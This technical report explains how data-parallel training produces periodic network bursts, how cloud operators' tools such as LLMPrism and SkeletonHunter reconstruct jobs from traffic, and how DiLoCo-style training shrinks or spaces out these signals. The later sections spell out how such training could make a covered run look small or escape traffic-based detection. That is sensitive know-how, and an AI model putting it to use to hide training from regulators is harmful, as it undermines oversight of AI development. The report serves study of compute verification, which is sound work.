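# Communication-Efficient AI Training and the Network Signal of Synchronization

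## How ordinary training loads a network and what an observer can measure

Communication-efficient methods train a neural network on many machines while sending less data between them, or sending it less often. Engineers developed these methods to save bandwidth and to keep a run going when machines or links fail. Some, such as local SGD and its descendant DiLoCo, let groups of chips train independently for many steps between exchanges. Others shrink each message or let machines continue without waiting for one another.

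Ordinary large-scale training makes all its chips exchange data at every step, which produces regular, simultaneous bursts of network traffic. This report calls these bursts the synchronization signature. In the AI policy paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies renting out computing power use such patterns, among other signs, to tell training from other work without reading a customer's code or data. A training method that changes the exchanges also changes the signature, and how much of it remains depends on the method and on where an observer measures the traffic.

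### One training step

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In one training step, a machine runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, then works backward to calculate how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. This produces the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. An update rule called the optimizer then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the next step begins.

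The tutorial *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single GPU, the kind of processor most training uses, would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or word fragments. The usual way to shorten this is data-parallel training, in which several copies of the model start with identical parameters and each processes a different share of the batch.

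After the backward pass the copies hold different gradients, because they processed different text. If each applied its own, there would be as many different models as copies after one step, and they would drift further apart with every step after that. So with M copies and gradients g₁ to g_M, all of them compute the same average,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M,

and every copy applies g. The error on a batch is the average of the errors on its examples, so with equal shares g is the gradient that one enormous machine would have obtained from the whole batch, apart from rounding. The copies stay identical. The price is that a list as long as the model itself must cross the network at every step, and no copy can finish the step until the average arrives.

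### The ring all-reduce, with numbers

An all-reduce adds up data from many machines and gives each of them the result. In the crudest version, every machine sends its whole gradient to every other machine. A ring all-reduce produces the same result with much less traffic.

A model of 10 billion parameters, with gradients stored in 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, has a 20 GB gradient. Suppose eight groups of chips train the model, each holding one full copy, and a step takes 5 seconds. Under the crude scheme, each group would send 7 × 20 = 140 GB per step.

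In the ring, each group cuts its gradient into eight chunks of 2.5 GB and sends only to its right-hand neighbour. In the first round every group passes on one chunk, and the neighbour adds its own values for that chunk. It passes the sum along in the next round, and after seven rounds each group holds one chunk that contains the total from all eight. Seven more rounds carry the finished chunks around the ring until everybody has all of them. Dividing by eight gives the average. Each group has sent fourteen chunks, or 35 GB. In general each of M participants sends

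2(M − 1)/M × the size of the gradient.

The factor is 1.75 for eight groups and 1.998 for a thousand. Adding machines therefore hardly changes how much each one sends, which depends mainly on the size of the model. An observer who measured 35 GB per burst, and knew the number of groups and the bits per value, could calculate that the model has 10 billion parameters.

Averaged over the 5-second step, 35 GB is 56 Gbit/s. The traffic comes in bursts, however, because the machines have the gradient ready at about the same moment and send it as fast as the link permits. On a 400 Gbit/s link, the exchange takes 0.7 seconds, and the link carries no gradients for the other 4.3. On a link slower than 56 Gbit/s, the exchange would take longer than the whole step, and the chips would sit idle until it finished.

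The example's numbers are round but close to practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one gradient exchange about every 6.2 seconds for Meta's Llama training. The example spends 14% of the step on communication, which is on the low side. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at production records for five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs and found peaks between 20% and 55%, depending on the model.

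Avesani and colleagues also ran a small test, training a GPT-2-sized model on seven single-GPU machines with 10 Gbit/s links. They captured the packets and identified the synchronization bursts. With seven GPUs, the exchange took 340 milliseconds of a 1,390-millisecond step. The ring formula predicts about 350 milliseconds for the 256 MB gradient that the tutorial assumes elsewhere. With two GPUs, they measured 170 milliseconds, while the formula predicts 205. The link could not have carried 256 MB in 170 milliseconds, so either the gradient was smaller or some of the exchange happened during computation. The test is therefore good evidence that the bursts occur, but weaker evidence that the formula is accurate.

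Real systems depart from the single clean burst in several ways. Software can start sending the gradients of the model's last layers while the backward pass is still working through the earlier ones, which makes the burst last longer and lowers its peak. Some systems arrange the all-reduce as a tree, which keeps the average volume per machine the same but changes which pairs of machines communicate. Under full sharding, each chip stores only part of the model and fetches the missing parameters as it needs them. According to Avesani and colleagues, this raises the volume to about 1.5 times the standard amount, with three exchanges per step instead of one. In the worked example, the volume would be roughly 52 GB. All of these traffic patterns still repeat at every step.

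### Four features of the signal

The same four features serve to compare every training method in this report.

| Feature | Meaning | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Time from the start of one burst to the start of the next | 5 seconds |
| Peak rate | Highest traffic rate during a burst | 400 Gbit/s per group |
| Total volume | Data sent over a step, a day or a whole run | 35 GB per group per step, about 605 TB per group per day |
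| Concurrency | Which machines communicate at the same time | All eight groups |

These quantities can change independently. With an 800 Gbit/s link, the peak doubles and the burst shrinks to 0.35 seconds, but each group still sends 35 GB. They also require different measurements. An observer can measure total volume with just a running count of bytes. Measuring the period requires readings spaced more closely than the bursts, and measuring concurrency requires records from many machines with synchronized clocks.

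Network engineers describe training traffic similarly. Meta (2024) reported that it consists of a few repetitive, predictable flows that switch on and off on a scale of milliseconds. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, which describes a network that Alibaba built for training, contrasts the millions of small flows in general cloud computing, each below about 10 Gbit/s, with the handful of periodic bursts per server in training, which can reach 400 Gbit/s. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) says that ordinary cloud traffic is predictable in aggregate but random in its details, whereas training traffic is predictable in its details as well. Li and colleagues could work out from the configuration alone, before the run began, which GPUs would exchange data and how much.

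This regularity has limits. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, part of the traffic depends on the text, and Li and colleagues call it only semi-predictable. Traffic can also continue between bursts. When machines are arranged in a pipeline, each passes intermediate results to the next, and *HyGra* (2026), a paper on simulating training networks, describes steady, long-lived flows once the pipeline is full.

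### How inference differs

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has only a forward pass. It produces no gradients, so copies of a model that serve different users have nothing to average. Its timing depends on when users send requests, which arrive in irregular bursts. Researchers usually model these bursts with a Gamma distribution, according to *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025), and *TokenScale* (2025) shows the same bursts in production records.

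Transfer size alone is a poor way to tell training from inference, because answering prompts can also move a lot of data. Many services use one set of machines to read the prompt and another to write the answer, so the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the prompt, must cross the network. *NetKV* (Ojewale, 2026) gives the size of this cache as about 40 GB for a 128,000-token prompt to Llama-3-70B, which is more than a group sends in one step of the worked example. But the next request may come at any time, with a prompt a hundredth as long, and its cache may go to a different machine, whereas training repeatedly sends the same amount among the same machines.

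Inference can be periodic too. A model that does not fit on one chip needs an all-reduce in every layer to combine partial results, and if it does not fit in one server either, those exchanges move onto slower networks outside the server. The model generates one token at a time and runs through all its layers for each, so the exchanges repeat at intervals far shorter than a training step. Batch inference also produces a fairly regular load when the operator feeds in a new batch of similar prompts whenever the last one finishes. A steady rhythm is therefore weak evidence of training unless the observer also measures the volume per cycle and identifies the machines taking part.

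### Where the observer stands

Most of the bytes in a large training run never reach a switch. When a model spans several chips, those chips often split the arithmetic of each layer and combine results several times per layer, which engineers call tensor parallelism. Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of traffic volume in models of 39 to 145 billion parameters. Engineers try to keep this traffic on the scale-up network, the very fast links inside a server or rack. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) models five patterns of training traffic, and in all of them at least 80% stays inside the server.

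Those inner links are hard to monitor. Avesani and colleagues note that inspecting their traffic directly takes specialized hardware, and that the makers of proprietary links disclose little about them. Counters on the chips are a substitute, but reading them usually requires running software on the server, and a customer who rents "bare metal" machines controls all the software on them. The provider still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues point out, which makes it an attractive place to measure.

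The scale-out network connects servers and racks through switches, and the gradient exchange in the worked example would be visible there. Many clusters wrap this traffic in ordinary internet packets, which standard tools can capture. Switches can also keep flow records, which log the sender, receiver, time, duration and amount of data sent, but not the content. Operators already use standard switch telemetry to track congestion, and *LLMPrism* (2025), a paper on diagnosing slow training runs, says that traffic mirroring is commonly available to them but underused.

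An observer who has the equipment may still not get a usable signal. A byte counter read once a minute averages over twelve steps of the worked example, so it gives the correct volume but shows a flat 56 Gbit/s instead of bursts. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a single switch has information only about the devices attached to it. To establish that eight groups burst together, an observer has to combine the records of several switches.

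Ordinary training at a single site puts little traffic on the links between sites. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025) note in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, an expired draft for an internet standards body, that centralized training need not use the internet at all, while inference for outside users must. Providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes bill for it, so they can see when a very large cluster works hard for weeks but exchanges little with the outside, which may indicate training. A run split across two sites does send traffic between them. Suppose four of the eight groups sit at each site. A ring that passes through all the groups at one site and then all those at the other crosses between the sites once in each direction, so the connecting link carries 35 GB each way per step. An observer on that link could measure the traffic's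 period, peak and volume, but could not tell whether eight groups or eight hundred produced it.

### The proposal to classify workloads

Heim and colleagues started from an enforcement problem. Executive Order 14110, then in force in the US, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but regulators had little beyond the developers' word to check this against. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. From this it can work out the most computation the customer could have done, but it can infer little about the purpose, since the same cluster could train one very large model over three months, train several small ones, or answer users' questions. Reading the customer's code would reveal the purpose, but providers promise not to, and the paper treats such access as unacceptable.

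The paper proposed classifying workloads from data that providers mostly hold already. It predicted that large training runs in 2024 would stand out by their number of chips (tens of thousands), fairly constant chip use, communication patterns within and between servers that match known ways of dividing up training, and little outside traffic. In six interviews, commercial providers said that they often collect such data to run their services. In the process the paper outlines, the provider starts with the few customers who have enough hardware, collects a declaration of what each intends to do, checks it with an automatic classifier, and looks further where the classifier's result is uncertain.

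Traffic between servers was thus one clue among several, and the paper did not test it. In the best-known result it cites, classifiers told apart ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using measurements taken inside servers. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that this was far from real use. Researchers had mostly generated the data by running the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and even a 5% error rate might be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

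They also warned that new algorithms and chips would later change the signatures, that customers might disguise their work, and that a run might be split among several providers. They argued that disguise reduces efficiency, perhaps enough to deter a customer whose run costs tens of millions of dollars, but they gave no measurement of the loss. The argument is also weaker for communication-efficient training, which engineers adopt to save money and bandwidth rather than to hide anything. Such training might lose little efficiency, or even gain some where the network is poor.

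O'Gara and colleagues took up the idea a year later, after a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers. They suggest basing the classification on measurements at individual chips or network switches, and add that secure hardware could give more confidence that the measurements are genuine. They leave open which measurements work best and whether those measurements will still work as training techniques evolve. They say decentralized training may be a larger challenge in the future, because a verifier can't determine the size of a run without knowing how many clusters belong to it.

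Policymakers have come to rely on identifying training faster than researchers have tested whether it can be done. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many proposals for regulating computing power implicitly assume that training can be reliably identified, and it tests a classifier on measurements from individual machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that classification can currently separate training from inference as long as their signatures stay distinct, but expects those signatures to become more similar as the two workloads converge.

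## What cloud operators have read from training traffic

One slow link or faulty machine can hold up a training job that uses thousands of GPUs, and the cloud operator usually can't look inside a customer's job to find the cause. Several operators have therefore built tools to infer what a job is doing from network traffic alone. They designed these tools to find faults rather than to enforce rules on training, and their customers had no reason to hide anything. Even so, the tools are the best available evidence of how much a provider can learn without reading code or data.

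### From flow records to a timeline

The most complete example is *LLMPrism*, which engineers at Huawei Cloud and researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong built for a platform that serves hundreds of internal users and partner companies. It has run there since October 2024. The operator knows which machines each customer rents, but not how many jobs the customer runs on them or how each job divides up its model. The switches copy the relevant parts of passing packets to a separate server, and the operator obtains flow records from these copies.

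The software first sorts GPUs into jobs. It starts with each GPU in its own group, goes through a short period of flow records, such as one minute, and merges the groups of any two GPUs that exchanged data. This can leave one job split into several groups, because traffic between GPUs in the same server doesn't pass through the switches. Suppose a job runs on four servers with eight GPUs each, and each GPU may exchange data over the network only with the GPUs in the same position in the other three servers. The flow records then show eight unconnected groups of four. But all eight groups occupy the same four servers, which the operator can check against its own plan of the cluster, so the software merges them into one job of 32 GPUs.

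Next the software looks for the boundaries between training steps. For each pair of GPUs that communicate, it lists the time gaps between successive flows, which are short within a step and much longer between steps. It then uses a statistical method, Bayesian online change-point detection, to compute the probability at each entry that the pattern has just changed. It marks a boundary where this probability exceeds 95%.

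The software then uses flow sizes to identify the kind of traffic each pair carries. In pipeline traffic, every transfer has the same size. The data-parallel exchange of gradients is much larger and usually travels as several flows of different sizes. So the software counts the distinct sizes in each step. If the most common count across steps is one, it labels the pair as pipeline. Otherwise, it labels the pair as data-parallel.

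Missing records can make a data-parallel pair look like a pipeline pair. A final pass corrects this using the rule that if GPU A averages gradients with B, and B does so with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group. Once the pairs are labeled, the last data-parallel flow in each cycle marks the end of a training step. The software treats the gaps between flows as computation, which gives it a timeline for every GPU.

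On an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the software identified 19 jobs from one minute of flow records, and the operators confirmed the result with the jobs' owners. The researchers also tested it on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each whose configuration they knew, and it labeled every communicating pair correctly from one minute of records. Without the final pass, accuracy was 96% with one minute of records and 99.6% with ten. For another 1,024-GPU job, the timeline had an error of at most 0.3% when compared with logs from inside the training software.

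These results show that flow records reveal the structure of a training job in great detail, at least for the kinds of jobs on this platform. They don't establish that the software can distinguish training from other workloads. The test ran on a training cluster, so it couldn't measure how often the software mistakes inference for training. The procedure also has no step for checking whether a job is training. The grouping stage would merge any machines that exchange data, including inference servers, and the labelling stage can assign only two labels. For instance, the KV cache that one inference server passes to another varies in size with the prompt, so the software would probably label that pair data-parallel under its rule about sizes.

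A provider that wanted to classify workloads would have to add its own test, perhaps of how regular the steps are in timing and volume. Such a test might work, since *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training traffic as many simultaneous medium-to-large flows and inference traffic as small-to-medium messages, with a few megabytes per operation in the exchanges typical of mixture-of-experts models. But this is a general description by network engineers with no error rate, and the large KV caches of long prompts don't fit it.

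### Bursts on other operators' networks

Alibaba Cloud recovers similar information from a cruder measurement. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system for a service with more than 40,000 GPUs. Customers run training jobs on the service in containers, which are software packages that the operator can start and stop quickly. The system measures how much traffic passes through each network card every second and uses no record of who sent data to whom.

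In a typical container, this traffic rose in regular peaks and fell almost to nothing between them. A training step on the service usually takes about 30 seconds. The peaks reached 15 Gbit/s, but each reading is an average over a full second, and Liu and colleagues note that the true peak was close to the card's maximum speed. The cards on the cluster they studied run at 200 or 400 Gbit/s. At those speeds, sending 15 gigabits (a little under 2 GB) would take roughly 40 to 75 milliseconds, so the card would have been idle for more than 90% of the second recorded as its peak. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that sending a few gigabytes at ByteDance typically takes tens of milliseconds. ByteDance's tool works from inside the communication software, so a cloud provider could use it only with the customer's cooperation.

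Alibaba's system infers a job's layout by comparing the traffic patterns of its network cards. All copies of the model do the same work on different text, so cards in the same position in different copies show the same pattern of bursts. The software converts each card's traffic into a frequency spectrum and groups the cards whose spectra match. It looks for groups of nearly equal size and never puts two cards from the same server into one group. The size of a group equals the number of model copies. If a job with 512 GPUs produces 64 groups of eight cards, it has eight copies, each spread over 64 GPUs. Small delays between groups show the order of the pipeline stages, because the first stage always sends its burst before the second.

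So a provider can learn a lot from byte counts alone, if it reads them every second at every card. The evidence that the system is reliable is weaker than its published figures suggest, though. Its precision of 98.2% and recall of 99.3% are for detecting network failures, which it was built to find, and don't measure how often it gets the layout right. As at Huawei, the operator already knew that the jobs were training. Liu and colleagues also warn that the inference can fail when a customer is only debugging, or when a new way of dividing up the work produces unfamiliar traffic. Communication-efficient training could well produce such traffic.

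Slower measurements miss the bursts altogether, as the once-a-minute counter did in the worked example. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan used exclusively by one language-model project. The operators read the network cards' counters about once a minute. In the busiest minute of a 64-server job, each port carried 22.6 GB/s in both directions combined, a little under a quarter of its capacity. The operators caution that their readings may understate the real peaks.

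The operators had a second problem with the switch counters, which add up the traffic of every job on the same part of the network. When a 32-server job and a six-server job ran at the same time, the operators could not attribute the total to either. Flow records avoid this problem because they list the sender and receiver.

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes equipment that takes a reading every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. The engineers found that when one machine lags during an exchange, the ports of all the healthy machines alternate between full speed and idleness. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the measurement is simple. The paper also gives step times for two test jobs, 0.67 seconds for a reduced version of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers and 2.95 seconds for Nemotron 3 Ultra on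 64. Alibaba's one-second readings are frequent enough for 30-second steps but would be too slow to show a 0.67-second cycle.

NVIDIA's switches also spread each flow's packets evenly over the available links, so a monitor on one link would probably record the rhythm of the job's traffic but only a fraction of its volume.

Real training traffic is highly repetitive, but not perfectly so. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) includes a trace of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 GPUs. Flows overlapped and competed for links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct combinations, so the average combination occurred about 44 times. In *Holmes*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured training at Tencent on tens of thousands of GPUs and found that some steps took more than twice as long as normal, so a detector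 that required an exact period would miss real training jobs.

### How much of the traffic is gradient exchange

If a training job exchanged less gradient data, the effect on the traffic observed at a switch would depend on what else the switch carries. Operators' figures for this other traffic vary widely.

On the Japanese cluster, at the peak of the 64-server job, each GPU moved about 502 GB/s over the links inside its server, 22 times as much as over its network port. By contrast, *NIXT* (2026) reports that for Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 GPUs of a production cluster, 70.4% of the bytes in collective operations crossed the network cards and 29.6% stayed on the fast links inside the servers. So the share of more than 99% that Li and colleagues measured for tensor parallelism does not hold generally. The share of traffic that reaches the switches depends heavily on how a developer divides up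 the model.

Even on the switched network, gradients may account for little of the activity. Konishi and colleagues profiled a benchmark with a 175-billion-parameter model on 32 servers. Of the time GPUs spent in communication routines, 91% went to transfers between pipeline stages and less than 4% to averaging gradients. *MCCL* (2026) lists exchanges of 2.6 GB and 5.3 GB within the data-parallel groups of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but puts their combined share of training time at about 0.7%. Someone watching a single pipelined group of servers might see much the same traffic whether or not that group averaged its gradients with others at every step.

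### What would remain if islands exchanged less often

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a network classifier on DiLoCo-style or asynchronous training. The detectors that researchers have tested for policy purposes use other signals, such as the chip counters in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* or the simulated power draw in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). What follows is therefore inferred from the published procedures of the operators' tools.

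The worked example in the previous section had eight groups of chips, a step of 5 seconds and 35 GB per exchange. Suppose each group became an island that synchronized internally at every step but exchanged updates with the other islands only every hundred steps. If the exchange stayed the same size, there would be one burst between islands every 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. *LLMPrism* relies on three regularities, and this change affects them differently.

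| Regularity | Inside an island | Between islands |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | Holds | Holds, but a short record usually misses the exchange |
| Steady repetition | Holds at every step | Holds, with a period a hundred times longer |
| A data-parallel exchange closes each step | Holds if the island's servers average gradients among themselves | Fails, because the exchange closes a round of a hundred steps |

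The software would first fail at grouping GPUs into jobs. A one-minute record taken at a random moment would include an exchange between islands only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, the software would find eight separate jobs, each an eighth of the true size. If a rule applies only to runs above some threshold, a run that it covers could therefore appear too small to qualify.

In principle, any record longer than about eight minutes would be enough to join all eight islands, because the software merges two groups of GPUs if the record contains even one flow between them. Longer records could also merge unrelated jobs. More than half of the containers on Alibaba's service last less than an hour, so a GPU could work for two customers within one long record. However, the operator knows when each rental begins and ends, and could split the records at those times.

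Detecting the rhythm of exchanges between islands requires a longer observation. Ten ordinary exchanges take 50 seconds, while ten exchanges between islands take 83 minutes. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with about 15 minutes of traffic, which would contain one or two exchanges between islands, far too few to establish a frequency. Irregular steps like those at Tencent make detection harder, because a single long pause or unusual burst could have many causes. The same disturbance recurring every hundredth step for days would be much stronger evidence of exchanges between islands.

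Whether the software can still reconstruct a step-by-step timeline depends on what an island contains. If many servers in the island average gradients among themselves, each step still ends with a data-parallel exchange, as in ordinary training on a smaller scale, and the software could reconstruct the island's timeline as before.

An island could also hold a single copy of the model, split across several servers as a pipeline. It would then have no internal data-parallel exchange to mark the end of a step, but its traffic would still be regular. Li and colleagues followed one GPU during the training of a 145-billion-parameter model and found that it transmitted in repeating blocks of constant duration. Training software divides each batch into smaller portions, and a step with m portions produces 2m blocks, m in the forward pass and m in the backward pass. A provider could look for those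 blocks instead, but would need a different detector.

An island is hardest to observe from the switches when it fits inside one server, or inside one rack whose chips share the fast inner links. Between exchanges, it would send no training traffic through the switched network. On a 400 Gbit/s link, the switches would carry 0.7 seconds of traffic every 500 seconds, which could look much like a scheduled backup. Such an island could train only a model that fits in a single server or rack.

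In asynchronous training, machines send their updates whenever they are ready, so their bursts no longer coincide. Huawei's method of grouping GPUs would still work, because it depends on which GPUs exchange data and ignores the exact timing. Alibaba's method, which compares the rhythms of network cards, would have much less information to use if each copy of the model ran at its own pace.

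## Algorithms that synchronize less often and the traffic they produce

A data-parallel run can cut its gradient traffic by skipping most of the exchanges. Each machine updates its own copy of the model for several steps, then all the machines average their parameters and continue from the average. The copies diverge between averaging rounds, and researchers have studied for decades how far they can diverge without harming training.

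### From a single average to local SGD

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) traces periodic synchronization back to a 1993 paper by Mangasarian and Solodov. In the most extreme version, one-shot averaging, the machines train separately and average their results only once, at the end. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) points out that an early analysis of this method allowed at most one pass through the data, which is generally too little training. Other researchers averaged more often. In 2017, McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging, which trains a shared model on mobile phones while each phone keeps its data private.

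Stich analyzed a version called local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic update rule, which subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from the parameters. In local SGD, M machines each apply this rule to their own copy of the parameters and replace it with the average of all the copies every H steps. Local SGD is ordinary data-parallel training when H = 1 and one-shot averaging when H equals the length of the run.

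In ordinary training, M machines can make progress M times as fast as one because averaging their gradients divides the variance of the random noise by M. In local SGD, each machine computes its gradients at a slightly different point, so this argument works only if the copies of the model stay close together. Stich proved that their mean squared distance from the average is at most 4η²G²H², where η is the learning rate, G limits the size of the gradients, and H is the interval between synchronizations. The limit on drift therefore grows with both the learning rate and the interval.

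Stich used this bound to show that local SGD keeps the full speedup as long as H grows no faster than √(T/(Mb)), where T is the number of steps and b is the number of examples each machine processes per step. A run four times as long can use an interval twice as long, so it needs only twice as many exchanges. The proof covers strongly convex problems, which have a single lowest point and curve upward in every direction from it. Neural networks don't have this property, and for problems without it Stich cites a stricter limit from Yu and colleagues, under which doubling the interval requires a run sixteen times as long.

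In practice, synchronization intervals were shorter than even these limits allowed. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that most researchers exchanged updates at least every 20 steps. It also cites a large 2021 study of image classifiers, in which Ortiz and colleagues found that local SGD struggled at scale, even with intervals of about eight steps.

### DiLoCo

Douillard and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, raised the interval to 500 steps for language models. Their method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, splits a run into islands. Every island starts a round with the same parameters, θ. It then takes H training steps on its own share of the data using AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size of each parameter according to its recent gradients. At the end of the round, island i has parameters θᵢ and computes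 its outer gradient,

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.

The order of subtraction lets Δᵢ play the part of a gradient. Optimizers subtract gradients, and subtracting Δᵢ from θ gives θᵢ, the point the island reached. An all-reduce then averages the outer gradients of all M islands:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.

DiLoCo feeds this average to a second optimizer, the outer optimizer, which uses Nesterov momentum. Momentum means that each update also includes a fading memory of earlier ones. *SNOO* (2025), a paper on this type of optimizer, writes the rule in two lines:

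b ← μb + Δ

θ ← θ − η(μb + Δ)

Here b is the memory, μ sets how slowly it fades, and η is now the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. All the islands then start the next round from the new θ.

Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 1.00, and two islands move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. Under DiLoCo, b is 0.08 after the first line, and the update is 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.08), or about 0.106. This moves the parameter to 0.894, further than either island moved it.

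The memory makes a bigger difference in later rounds. If the outer gradient stayed at 0.08, the updates would grow toward η/(1 − μ) = 7 times its size. If it kept that size but switched sign every round, the updates would settle at only 1.03 times its size. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions where the outer gradient keeps the same sign from round to round, and adds almost nothing where the sign alternates.

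### Why momentum beats plain averaging

Plain averaging is the special case η = 1 and μ = 0. Douillard and colleagues tried it as the outer optimizer, along with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Both did poorly, and Nesterov momentum gave the best results. They suspect that Nesterov momentum's correction is especially useful for outer gradients that summarize hundreds of steps.

An experiment in the DiLoCo paper suggests that combining islands accounts for only part of the method's benefit. The experiment used a single island, so there was nothing to average or send, and applied the outer optimizer to that island's own change in weights every 500 steps. The model still learned faster and finished better than with AdamW alone.

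In *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) proved that an outer learning rate above 1 can compensate for local steps that are too small, but no outer rate can compensate for local steps that are too large. In the worst case, they found no advantage in an outer rate below 1. They also showed that when the outer optimizer uses momentum, the rate adjusted for momentum plays a similar role. For DiLoCo, that adjusted rate is the factor of 7 calculated above, so its outer rate of 0.7 doesn't contradict their result. They further proved that Nesterov momentum in the outer optimizer makes the penalty for drift shrink faster as the number of rounds grows. These proofs assume convex problems and plain SGD within each round, so they make DiLoCo's success less surprising but don't fully explain it.

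Momentum also complicates the choice of interval. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, studied when the outer updates settle down and when they grow out of control. Let λ be the fraction of the distance to the lowest point that an island covers in one round, along one direction. On simple bowl-shaped problems, the updates are stable on average if

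0 < ηλ < 2(1 + μ)/(1 + 2μ).

With μ = 0.9, the upper limit is about 1.36. DiLoCo's η of 0.7 stays below that limit for any λ up to 1, which covers every synchronization interval as long as the local steps don't overshoot.

Even when the average error shrinks, the typical error can grow without limit because each round adds noise from its random choice of training examples. Sharma and colleagues found that the batch size determines whether a longer interval between synchronizations eventually reduces this noise or amplifies it. Adding islands helps, but the number required can grow exponentially with the interval. Their theory covers SGD rather than AdamW, so the formulas don't transfer exactly to DiLoCo. Still, they give a reason why an engineer can't simply multiply the interval by ten and leave the other settings alone.

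### The same burst, a hundred times less often

An outer gradient has one number per parameter, like an ordinary gradient. Each exchange in DiLoCo is therefore as large as one in data-parallel training if both use the same number of bits per value, but the islands make fewer exchanges.

With H = 100, each of the eight islands in the worked example still produces a 0.7-second burst of 35 GB, but only once every 500 seconds. The average rate falls from 56 to 0.56 Gbit/s, but the peak is still 400 Gbit/s. With the 500-step interval that Douillard and colleagues chose, the burst would come about every 42 minutes.

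DiLoCo doesn't shrink the burst of traffic at each exchange, which also limits how much it helps on a slow network, because the islands stop training until the exchange finishes. The exchange would take 28 seconds on a 10 Gbit/s link. On a 1 Gbit/s link it would take 280 seconds, more than half as long as the training between exchanges.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) simulated this effect for a model of 10 billion parameters with steps of 0.8 seconds. Data-parallel training needed a link of 268 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34 Gbit/s, about an eighth as much, even though its total traffic was a hundred times smaller. At a target of 50%, DiLoCo reduced the requirement from 105 to 1.7 Gbit/s, a factor of about 60.

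### Streaming DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo makes three changes to deal with the burst. First, it divides the model into fragments of several layers each and synchronizes them at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the islands exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350, so each fragment still gets 100 local steps between exchanges. The total traffic stays the same, but each exchange is smaller.

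The second change lets the islands keep training while a fragment is in transit. An island sends its outer gradient for the fragment, then trains for a set number of steps before it needs the average. Its local copy of the fragment has changed by then, so the island applies the outer optimizer to the last synchronized version and blends the result with its current values, for example in equal parts. Douillard and colleagues used a delay of one step in their main experiments and advise a maximum of five.

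The third change is to send each value of the outer gradient in 4 bits. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so the sender rounds every value to plus or minus a power of two. The islands still compute locally in 32 bits, and the receivers also add up the values in 32 bits.

Douillard and colleagues report that the full Streaming DiLoCo method exchanged 400 times less data than data-parallel training for a model of 1 billion parameters, at similar quality. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduces the traffic by a factor of 100, and sending values in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces it by another factor of four. This ratio is more trustworthy than the paper's absolute amounts, which are 441 terabytes for data-parallel training and 1.10 terabytes for Streaming DiLoCo. Sending 441 terabytes over a 1 Gbit/s link would take about 980 hours, but the same table lists 109 hours for the run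 over such a link, so the unit may be terabits.

In the worked example with 20 fragments, the method produces one exchange every five steps, or 25 seconds. A fragment has 500 million parameters, which take up 0.25 GB at 4 bits each. The ring all-reduce multiplies this by 1.75, so each island sends 0.44 GB, assuming the totals are also sent at 4 bits each. If the transfer takes one full training step, its peak rate is 0.7 Gbit/s.

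| In the worked example, per group | Data-parallel | DiLoCo | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 5 seconds | 500 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Data per exchange | 35 GB | 35 GB | 0.44 GB |
| Peak rate | 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | 0.7 Gbit/s if spread over one step |
| Average rate | 56 Gbit/s | 0.56 Gbit/s | 0.14 Gbit/s |
| Total per day | 605 TB | 6 TB | 1.5 TB |

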